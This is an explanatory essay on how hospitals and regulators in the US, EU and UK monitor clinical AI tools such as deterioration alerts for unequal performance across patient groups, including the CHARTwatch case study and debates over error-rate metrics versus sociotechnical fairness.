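Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to a hospital's use of a tool, whoever built it. A 2024 rule under that section, § 92.210, bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. Since 1 May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination in certain tools.

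What counts as reasonable is vague. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to healthcare providers from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists ways to identify risk, such as reading published studies and asking vendors which inputs a tool uses. Its suggestions for reducing risk include auditing tools in real-world conditions and monitoring them for discrimination. All of these steps are optional. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small provider. Even so, the example hospital might satisfy the rule without learning about group B's 65%.

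The duty to look for risk covers tools whose inputs measure a trait that section 1557 protects. Most deterioration alerts probably qualify because they use age. But the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied left out race, so it is doubtful whether the duty would have required a hospital to check it for racial bias. The letter is not entirely consistent on this point, because it gives pulse oximeters as an example of a tool whose risk hospitals may have to reduce, although an oximeter takes no input for race. The general ban on discrimination applies whether or not a tool's inputs measure a protected trait.

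The rule is still in force, but it is unclear how strictly the government will enforce it. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that a court struck down only the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, which do not include § 92.210. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS had reorganised and removed several online compliance resources, making its intentions less clear.

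HHS has since concluded that the provisions in its Title VI regulations that judge discrimination by its effects went beyond the statute's ban on intentional discrimination. Title VI is the main federal law against racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. A gap in sensitivity between patient groups is usually an unintended effect. HHS's conclusion concerns different regulations from § 92.210, but it suggests that this administration would give a measured gap less weight than the last one would have.

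### The end of the AI label

Since January 2025, the most specific American rule on fairness monitoring has come from ONC's certification programme for electronic health records. It has required certified software that supplies a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes", which cover the tool's training data, intended use and performance. Several concern fairness, including how the developer monitors it over time and how the tool performs on local data. Developers can mark some items as unavailable, so the rule has never guaranteed that hospitals will see error rates by group.

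ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, abolishes the label. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep their risk management practices under review, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

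ONC dropped much of its original plan. The law firm Reed Smith counted 34 of 60 certification criteria that the proposal would have removed, and the final rule removed 14. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts that ONC kept its plan to remove the AI label, even though most people who commented on that part opposed it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

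The last reason is weaker than it sounds because many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For those tools, the hospital's duty under section 1557 is the main federal protection left. One way to fulfil that duty is to ask the vendor for information, but the vendor will soon have no federal duty to provide it. Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so again with every model update.

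### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting information about a device's use after sale. For all but the lowest risk class, they must also write regular safety reports, which include an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device. They must also report any significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. A vendor could meet these requirements with figures for all patients combined.

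The AI Act goes further by requiring vendors of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. The article on monitoring doesn't mention patient groups, but the technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, and the instructions must give performance by group where appropriate. Monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act, which suggests that vendors should keep measuring accuracy by group after sale.

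Hospitals must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system operates, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is rather short for detecting a gap. At the example hospital, six months of data contain 80 deteriorations in group B, which gives a minimum detectable gap of 16 points. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have about a one in four chance of missing the 15-point gap.

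None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set their start date for devices at 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Device makers had complained about having to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. For now, European hospitals depend on the Medical Device Regulation and on what they can negotiate.

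### The United Kingdom

New surveillance rules under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. (Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.) Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents by fixed deadlines and review the data they collect. The rules cover all medical devices and do not specifically require manufacturers to break down an AI tool's errors by patient group. The MHRA has asked manufacturers applying for approval to describe how they will address bias, but this is before the product is in use. In October 2026, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI.

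Public hospitals also have a duty outside device law, because the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition, because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the court did not accept that as an excuse. The same duty applies to an NHS hospital that buys an alert, though it is uncertain how much checking a court would expect from the hospital.

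### Voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission accredits most hospitals in the United States. In September 2025, it worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, to publish guidance on using AI responsibly. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment, assess them for bias and report safety events confidentially. It is voluntary and sets no minimum performance for any patient group. Hospitals may still take it seriously, because Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's standards.

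Accreditation could eventually cover some of what regulators don't. The American College of Radiology has begun developing an accreditation process for radiology AI, and Stanford HAI wants it to include real-time monitoring. Meanwhile, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as a variable.

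### How many hospitals check

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Most of the models came from the vendor of the hospital's health record system.

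The next year's figures look better. ONC reported that in 2024, 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The two analyses may not have counted hospitals in the same way, so the real improvement could be smaller. A hospital that compared men and women once, before launch, can also truthfully say that it evaluates models for bias. These surveys don't cover how many hospitals repeat the comparison, how many patients they use, or what they do when they find a gap.

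Vendors' public documents contain even less. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. It comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), whose reviewers read the approval documents for 692 devices and found a prospective study for surveillance after sale in 9.0% of them, or about 62 devices. People often quote the finding more broadly than this, but a vendor may monitor its product without mentioning a study in the summary, so the other 91% are not necessarily unmonitored.

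The same review found that only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the vendor's tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger set of 903 devices. Of the 505 with a clinical performance study, 29% had data by sex and 23% addressed age groups. A hospital that wants to know how a product performs for its older patients will therefore usually have to ask the vendor or measure the performance itself.

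### Large and small hospitals

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Hospitals without those advantages are also less likely to use predictive AI. In ONC's figures for 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

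Staffing explains part of the difference between hospitals. Someone has to link the prediction log to patient records, and a clinician needs 100 hours to read a sample of 300 charts. A health system can link the data once for all its hospitals. An independent rural hospital may have nobody who can do this, so it depends on what the vendor's dashboard displays.

The other problem is having too few patients, which more money would not solve. A hospital a tenth the size of the example, with the same alert and mix of patients, has 2,000 admissions a year. Of these, 200 are in group B, and 16 of those patients deteriorate. A year of perfect records would give the gap in sensitivity to within 25 points either way, and the hospital would have about a one in five chance of detecting the true gap of 15 points. It would need ten years to collect as much data as the example hospital collects in one,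 and by then the vendor would have replaced the model several times.

Runquist proposes a tiered approach, with a separate set of expectations for small hospitals and for those that mainly serve poor and uninsured patients. That seems unavoidable if every hospital is to do its own monitoring, but it is uncomfortable because the patients most likely to face an unfair tool may be in the hospitals least able to detect the unfairness.

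### The dispute over mandatory reporting

One argument for a mandate is that vendors gain little by publishing poor results for one patient group, and a hospital choosing between two alerts can't compare figures that neither vendor discloses. Stanford HAI argues that monitoring can't be left to individual hospitals alone, and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable it as a condition of deployment. Since vendors are often reluctant to reveal details of their models, an independent body may have to oversee the process.

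Hospitals also have a legal reason to avoid measuring whether a tool performs worse for some patient groups. When the HHS Office for Civil Rights decides whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider whether the hospital had notice that the tool could discriminate. A measured gap is notice, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have one on file. Avoiding measurement could also hurt the hospital's case, because the office also considers whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A measurement requirement that applied to every hospital would remove the temptation to avoid it.

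Supporters can also cite what a government found when it checked. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records showing that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The public learned this, including how often human review changed the result, only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The records don't cover differences between patient groups, and approving payments is a different task from predicting deterioration.

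Opponents reply that paperwork does not ensure safety. ONC observed that clinicians rarely opened the labels, which is a fair criticism of that rule, but several commenters told ONC that the labels were mainly useful to hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams, who read them before a tool goes live. The cost argument is hard to assess because HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings from HTI-5 covers the whole rule, and most of the criteria the rule removes have nothing to do with AI.

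Industry groups worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Applied to subgroup reporting, this worry is strongest for small developers, who would have to find enough patients in every group before they could sell anything.

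HHS's current leadership objects on principle. Paula Stannard, director of the Office for Civil Rights, said when announcing the Title VI change that the department would not press doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A hospital can count errors by race without treating patients differently by race. The objection is stronger against a mandate that penalizes gaps between groups, since the quickest way to close a gap may be to set a separate threshold for each group.

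The statistical objections are the most serious. If 1,000 hospitals each tested one gap at the usual 5% level, about 50 would report a significant difference even if the alert worked equally well for everyone. Many small hospitals with a real gap would report finding none. Mandatory reporting could also favour hospitals with incomplete records, because a hospital that leaves missed cases undiagnosed reports a higher sensitivity. If a regulator ranked hospitals by sensitivity, a hospital that started testing patients properly would fall in the ranking.

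These objections count against requiring every hospital to publish its own gap, but much less against requiring vendors to pool results from all their customers, with an agreed definition of the outcome and a check on a random sample of unflagged patients. A vendor with a hundred hospitals of 2,000 admissions each would have 1,600 deteriorations a year in group B and could measure the average gap to within about 2.5 points. Large hospitals would still need to check for local problems that the average hides.

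## Whether equal error rates make care fair

Suppose the example hospital closes its gap, so that the alert catches 80% of deteriorations in both groups and has the same false alarm rate in both. If staff still prevent a third of the flagged deteriorations in group A but only a tenth in group B, group A avoids 240 of its 900 deteriorations (27%) and group B avoids 13 of its 160 (8%). The alert now satisfies equalised odds, but group A still benefits far more.

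Cases like this are the main reason many researchers hold the sociotechnical view that fairness is a property of the whole system of software, staff, patients and institutions, not of the model alone.

### Judging software apart from its setting

The best-known statement of the view is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Computer scientists usually treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore whatever lies outside it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit works badly for fairness and name five "traps" it leads to. Their running example is criminal justice, but the traps are easy to find in hospitals.

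The framing trap is to leave out of the analysis the people who act on the output, such as the nurses who answer group B's flags. The portability trap is to assume that a tool that was fair in one place will be fair in another, even if one ward has a nurse for every four patients and the other has one for every ten. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, although people disagree about what fairness requires and have to settle it through argument, law and politics. The ripple effect trap is to ignore how new software changes people's behaviour. For example, nurses may start checking unflagged patients less often. The last trap, solutionism, is to assume that the remedy must be technical, when a second night nurse on group B's ward might help more than a new version of the alert.

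McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020) applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Ethical limitations of algorithmic fairness solutions in health care machine learning*. Differences between patient groups can come from biology, poverty or past discrimination, and often nobody can separate these causes. An analyst who equalises a model's outputs may therefore erase a difference that matters for treatment, or leave an unjust one in place.

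In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023), McCradden and colleagues propose that hospitals evaluate the "intervention ensemble", which is the tool together with all the practices that turn its output into a benefit for patients. For a deterioration alert, the ensemble would include the threshold, the phone the alert arrives on, the nurse's authority to call a doctor and the availability of an intensive care bed. Most drug trials already test a dose, a schedule and a kind of patient together in this way.

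The view has become fairly mainstream in medical journals. *The Lancet Digital Health* warned in a 2026 editorial that algorithmic bias extends far beyond technical fairness metrics and that hospitals must also address biased training data and the settings in which they use AI, according to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026). The journal also published a Viewpoint calling on researchers to rethink medical technology around social justice, as Quotidiano Sanità's *Sanità digitale. Il rischio è che gli algoritmi riproducano le disuguaglianze* (2026) reports.

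### From a flag to a benefit

The argument against relying on error rates starts from what has to happen before a patient gains anything from a flag. The patient has to reach the system in the first place. The system has to flag them, somebody has to act on the flag, and the treatment has to be available and to work. Roughly,

share of ill people who benefit = share reached × sensitivity × share treated × share helped by treatment

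Sensitivity is only one of the four factors, so two groups can have equal sensitivity and very unequal benefit.

Tuberculosis screening illustrates how equal detection rates can still lead to unequal care. By December 2024, a South African programme that uses software to read chest X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people with 33 mobile clinics, according to Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). The article warns that a seemingly objective assessment of need may reflect who can reach a clinic. Suppose the software catches 90% of cases among the people screened in each of two districts. In the first, 80% of people with tuberculosis reach a mobile clinic and 90% of those flagged complete treatment. In the second, 40% reach a clinic and 60% of those flagged complete treatment. Out of every 1,000 people with the disease, 648 complete treatment in the first district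 and 216 in the second.

Error rates can also omit patients whom the software does not assess. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses documented failures of clinical AI, including a Google system that screened for diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Beede and colleagues studied the system on site in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses photographed patients in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. A sensitivity calculated only from the graded images would exclude these patients.

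How staff respond can matter more than the model. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality fell by 18% after RWJBarnabas Health, a health system in New Jersey, linked Epic's Deterioration Index to automatic alerts for its rapid response teams. The index was already years old, and the new part was sending its alerts directly to a team that could go to the bedside.

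Clinicians can also act on software recommendations more often for some patient groups than for others. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* lists implicit bias, time pressure and the perceived relevance of the advice as possible reasons.

Fairness also depends on what the tool is for. Risk scores that predicted cost instead of illness are one example. Another is software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment so that a clinic can double-book their slots. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that such scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients, because the software predicted they were more likely to miss appointments and so put them in the overbooked slots. This would happen even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. A clinic could instead use the same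 predictions to offer a lift to patients who are likely to miss their appointments.

Equal error rates are not enough to make care fair, but they still matter. An alert can help only the patients it flags, so one that misses most of a group's deteriorations can do little for that group, however well staff respond.

### CHARTwatch, a deployed system

CHARTwatch is a deterioration alert used at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, on the general medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour it uses age, sex, blood tests and vital signs to sort patients into high, medium and low risk of death or transfer to intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff use these risk levels. Doctors and the charge nurse get an alert on their phones when a patient becomes high-risk. Charge nurses also receive a list twice a day,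 which they use to assign experienced nurses to high-risk patients. Once a day, the palliative care team gets the names of newly high-risk patients and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) checked this system for bias in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*. They compared patients admitted between late 2020 and mid-2022 with patients from before the launch, whose risk they calculated retrospectively. They grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood characteristics, and examined predictions, care and outcomes.

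| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictions | Sensitivity was similar across groups. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients. |
| Care | Staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and used more antibiotics. New code status orders for homeless patients rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. |
| Outcomes | Non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No group had a statistically significant change of its own. |

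An audit that stopped at the first row would have found a small problem with false alarms in old age and little else.

A code status order records whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient whose heart stops, and sometimes whether they should use a ventilator. These orders did not increase significantly among patients with homes. A favourable reading is that staff had rarely asked homeless patients what they wanted, and began to ask because the response pathway includes discussing the goals of care. Homeless patients had started from a low rate of orders, and many of the other patients may already have had one.

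A more troubling explanation is that staff were quicker to bring up limits on treatment with homeless patients. The total counts orders for full resuscitation together with orders that rule it out. *Real-time prediction of COVID-19 related mortality using electronic health records* warns that staff's perceptions of a patient's future quality of life are vulnerable to bias and influence both admission to intensive care and decisions to stop treatment. If such bias affected the conversations in Toronto, they would have been unfair even though the alert that prompted them was fair.

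Something other than the alert could also explain part of the rise. The study compared two periods without randomisation, and the second was during the pandemic. Hospitals also often fail to record that a patient is homeless. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness*, an American study, found that hospitals potentially missed homelessness in 39% of admissions, and that the patients they missed were younger and more often had family with them. Colacci and colleagues used a validated algorithm to identify homelessness, but any such method finds some kinds of homeless patients more easily than others.

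Reading the charts would help a lot to settle this. If 40 homeless patients had been eligible for an order, 27.5% would be 11 orders. In an afternoon, a clinician could read each order and check who had discussed it with the patient and what treatment followed.

Race, gender identity and language were missing or unreliable in the records, so Colacci and colleagues used neighbourhood measures in place of race and income. They also had no data on how clinicians responded to the alerts, so they could not tell whether differences in care came from the predictions or from the clinicians' responses. There were too few deaths and transfers to study combinations of traits.

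The results on deaths need similar care. Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs the hospital, reported a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths in *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, that evaluation covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and used 8,470 admissions to wards without the alert as a comparison.

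Non-palliative deaths exclude people who died under palliative care, and the system prompts the palliative care team to offer consultations. If five in every 1,000 patients moved to palliative care shortly before a death that would have happened anyway, non-palliative deaths would fall from 2.1% to 1.6% without anyone living longer. Those patients might have died more comfortably, which is a benefit, but a different one from living longer. Overall mortality did not change significantly in any group.

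The lack of significant changes within groups is weak evidence that the benefit was equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%, a hospital needs about 11,400 admissions in each period. Collecting that many from a group that makes up a tenth of this ward's patients would take more than 28 years before the launch and another 28 after it.

### Predictions that come true by doing harm

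A tool can also make care worse while its accuracy stays the same or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem, using the example of a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with good predicted survival. If fast-growing tumours predict early death but also respond best to radiotherapy, the hospital denies treatment to the patients who would benefit most, and they die early, as predicted.

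Suppose a model assigns 100 of 200 intensive care patients a 60% risk of death and the other 100 a 20% risk, and these risks are correct if everyone gets full treatment. The hospital then withholds full treatment from patients with a risk of 50% or more because it judges that such treatment would probably be futile. Without full treatment, 90 of the 100 higher-risk patients die.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld at high risk |
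|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths in the low-risk 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 82% |
| Specificity | 67% | 89% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 90% |

The policy causes 30 deaths, but all three measures improve. If it applied equally to groups A and B, their error rates would also be equal.

A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted 60 deaths and 90 occurred. But a hospital could easily mistake this for ordinary drift and recalibrate the score to 90%, after which the model would look excellent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions. Its calibration can stay the same only if patients with each score have the same outcomes as before, so acting on the score has not changed those outcomes. Good calibration after launch is therefore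 not a sign of success if the tool was supposed to prevent the event.

The harm can also predate the model. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 equally ill patients. In each group, 60 would die with full treatment and 90 without it, but doctors have been treating only group A. A model that learns from these records, with the patient's group as an input, will predict a 60% risk of death for group A and 90% for group B. Both predictions are calibrated. If the hospital flags all 200 patients, the positive predictive value is 60% in group A and 90% in group B, so the model seems to work better for group B, where more patients die because doctors withhold treatment.

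It is hard to know how often this happens, but the conditions for it are common. Many hospital deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death may partly be predicting that decision, as *Real-time prediction of COVID-19 related mortality using electronic health records* points out.

CHARTwatch has some of the same ingredients. Its developers counted transfer to palliative care among the outcomes the model learned to predict, and its output now goes to the palliative care team. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that 17% of alerted admissions ended in death or intensive care during the silent test, compared with 26% once staff could see the alerts. The silent figures come from January to May 2020, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital, so the rise proves very little. But an alert that prompts a transfer to intensive care does count as correct. (Such a transfer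 may be exactly what the patient needs, so a self-fulfilling prediction isn't necessarily a harmful one.)

### The case for measuring error rates anyway

One reply to the sociotechnical view is that some harms, such as a gap in missed deteriorations, cannot be detected without error rates. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (2023) tested a model that prompts palliative care consultations at three American hospitals. The researchers compared its performance by age, race, ethnicity, insurance and socioeconomic status, and found that it missed some marginalised patients who might have benefited. They described this as a first step and also called for an evaluation of the clinical impact.

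Critics can also object that "context" is a convenient excuse. A hospital whose alert has a sensitivity of 65% in group B can point out that those patients arrive later, have more complicated illnesses and live in harder circumstances. All of this may be true without obliging anyone to act, whereas a rule that every group must reach 70% requires someone to act or at least record why they didn't. The best protection against such excuses is to require a testable explanation. If late arrival is the cause, the alert should catch group B's early arrivals as often as group A's.

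Measuring error rates separately from patient outcomes also helps establish who is responsible. If a hospital tracked only deaths, the vendor could blame the nurses for a bad result and the hospital could blame the model. Error rates show the vendor's part, to the extent that the labels are accurate.

Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* that standard decision rules can reduce disparities by leaving less room for a clinician's prejudices, but can also spread the prejudices of whoever made them. Across the 690 instruments in the review, 73% of participants were White. Rejecting all such tools, however, would leave decisions to clinicians' unaided judgement, which can also be prejudiced.

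In a further reply, Barbosa da Silva (2026) accepts the argument about benefit and proposes measuring benefit too, so that fairness becomes a measurable component of how a health system performs. Subgroup net benefit, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues developed, partly meets this aim, but it relies on an assumed treatment effect rather than on observations of what staff did. Only 19 of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues reviewed were designed for health care.

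The two sides are fairly close, since most sociotechnical researchers don't want hospitals to stop counting errors and most defenders of metrics don't claim that equal error rates guarantee fair care. They still disagree about whether passing a fairness test should ever be enough to approve a tool, and about how a hospital should divide a small budget. On the budget question, the example hospital's numbers support the sociotechnical view, because group B would gain far more from faster responses to its flags than from equal sensitivity. Improving the model would be the better investment at a hospital where staff already respond equally well to everyone.

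### Tracking what happens after a flag

The simplest addition is to measure how staff respond to flags in each patient group. Besides response times, a hospital can track the share of flags that lead to treatment and the share that staff dismiss. Runquist advises health systems to build equity into clinical workflows and to make disparities visible, and these figures would help with both.

Pou-Prom and colleagues already had such a measure. The CHARTwatch pathway calls for vital signs every four hours after an alert, and they counted how often staff did this. The average rose from 65% of alerts in the first months to 74% a year later. During that time, a committee of doctors and nurses met regularly to refine the pathway, and new staff received training in it. But there was no comparison ward, so staff might have improved through practice alone.

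The hospital could split this figure by group. The ward has about 950 alerts a year, so a group with a tenth of them would have 95, enough to estimate its rate to within 9 percentage points. But a process measure is useful only to the extent that the process benefits patients. Taking vital signs more often helps patients only if someone acts on the readings, and the extra antibiotics in the CHARTwatch study may have included some that patients didn't need.

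To find out whether a measure changed more in one group than in another, the hospital has to test the difference between the two changes directly. Colacci and colleagues found that steroid prescribing rose in several groups, including men and people from better-off neighbourhoods, but this doesn't show that it rose more for them than for everyone else. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another can easily be the same size.

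### Reports from staff and patients

Staff notice problems that don't appear in any error rate. In March 2022, after feedback that a few patients were generating a very large number of alerts, the CHARTwatch team began silencing alerts after a patient's fifth. The change probably spared nurses some interruptions, but patients who stay long enough to reach that limit get no more alerts. Although other screens and emails still show their high risk, it would be worth checking who these patients are.

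Patients are in a worse position to report a problem, because those whom an alert missed have usually never heard of it. Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, describes an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody clearly has the job of correcting a clinical AI system. The proposed framework includes investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and giving them a way to seek redress. No hospital has yet shown that the framework finds more problems or fixes them faster.

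Reports are also biased, because people who speak the hospital's language and expect it to listen to them are more likely to complain. The group with the fewest reports may therefore receive the worst care. Hospitals should use the reports to identify kinds of failure and avoid comparing the number of reports between groups.

### A say over the goals

Advocates of the sociotechnical view also want patients to help decide what a tool is for. According to Unity Health Toronto, the CHARTwatch team began by asking patients, clinicians and hospital leaders what they would most want AI to predict. A leading answer from all three groups was which patients might become sick enough to need intensive care or die. Clinicians then recommended accepting about two false alerts for each true one. That ratio is as much a value judgement as a medical one, so patients could reasonably have a say in it. They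 could also have a say in the minimum sensitivity for each group and in what counts as a good outcome for someone near the end of life.

Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, recommend community advisory boards and design workshops that start before anyone collects data. Besides a moral reason, they give a practical one, which is that communities with good cause to distrust medical research are less willing to share their data, so models learn less about them and may serve them worse. In a survey they cite, 64% of patients from racial and ethnic minorities were comfortable with the use of their medical data to train AI. In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) also links racial equity to full participation and trust.

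The best evidence Kulkarni and Visweswaran offer is FAITH!, a programme in which researchers and Black churches in Minnesota designed a mobile health app together. It improved participants' heart health and their ability to use digital health tools, and more of them took part in research. This is encouraging, but the churches were helping to design a health programme for their own members, which is quite different from overseeing a hospital's alert. A hospital could test the idea at modest cost by letting a patient panel set the minimum sensitivity for some of its tools and a staff committee set it for the rest, then comparing their choices and how often anyone acts when a tool falls below its minimum.
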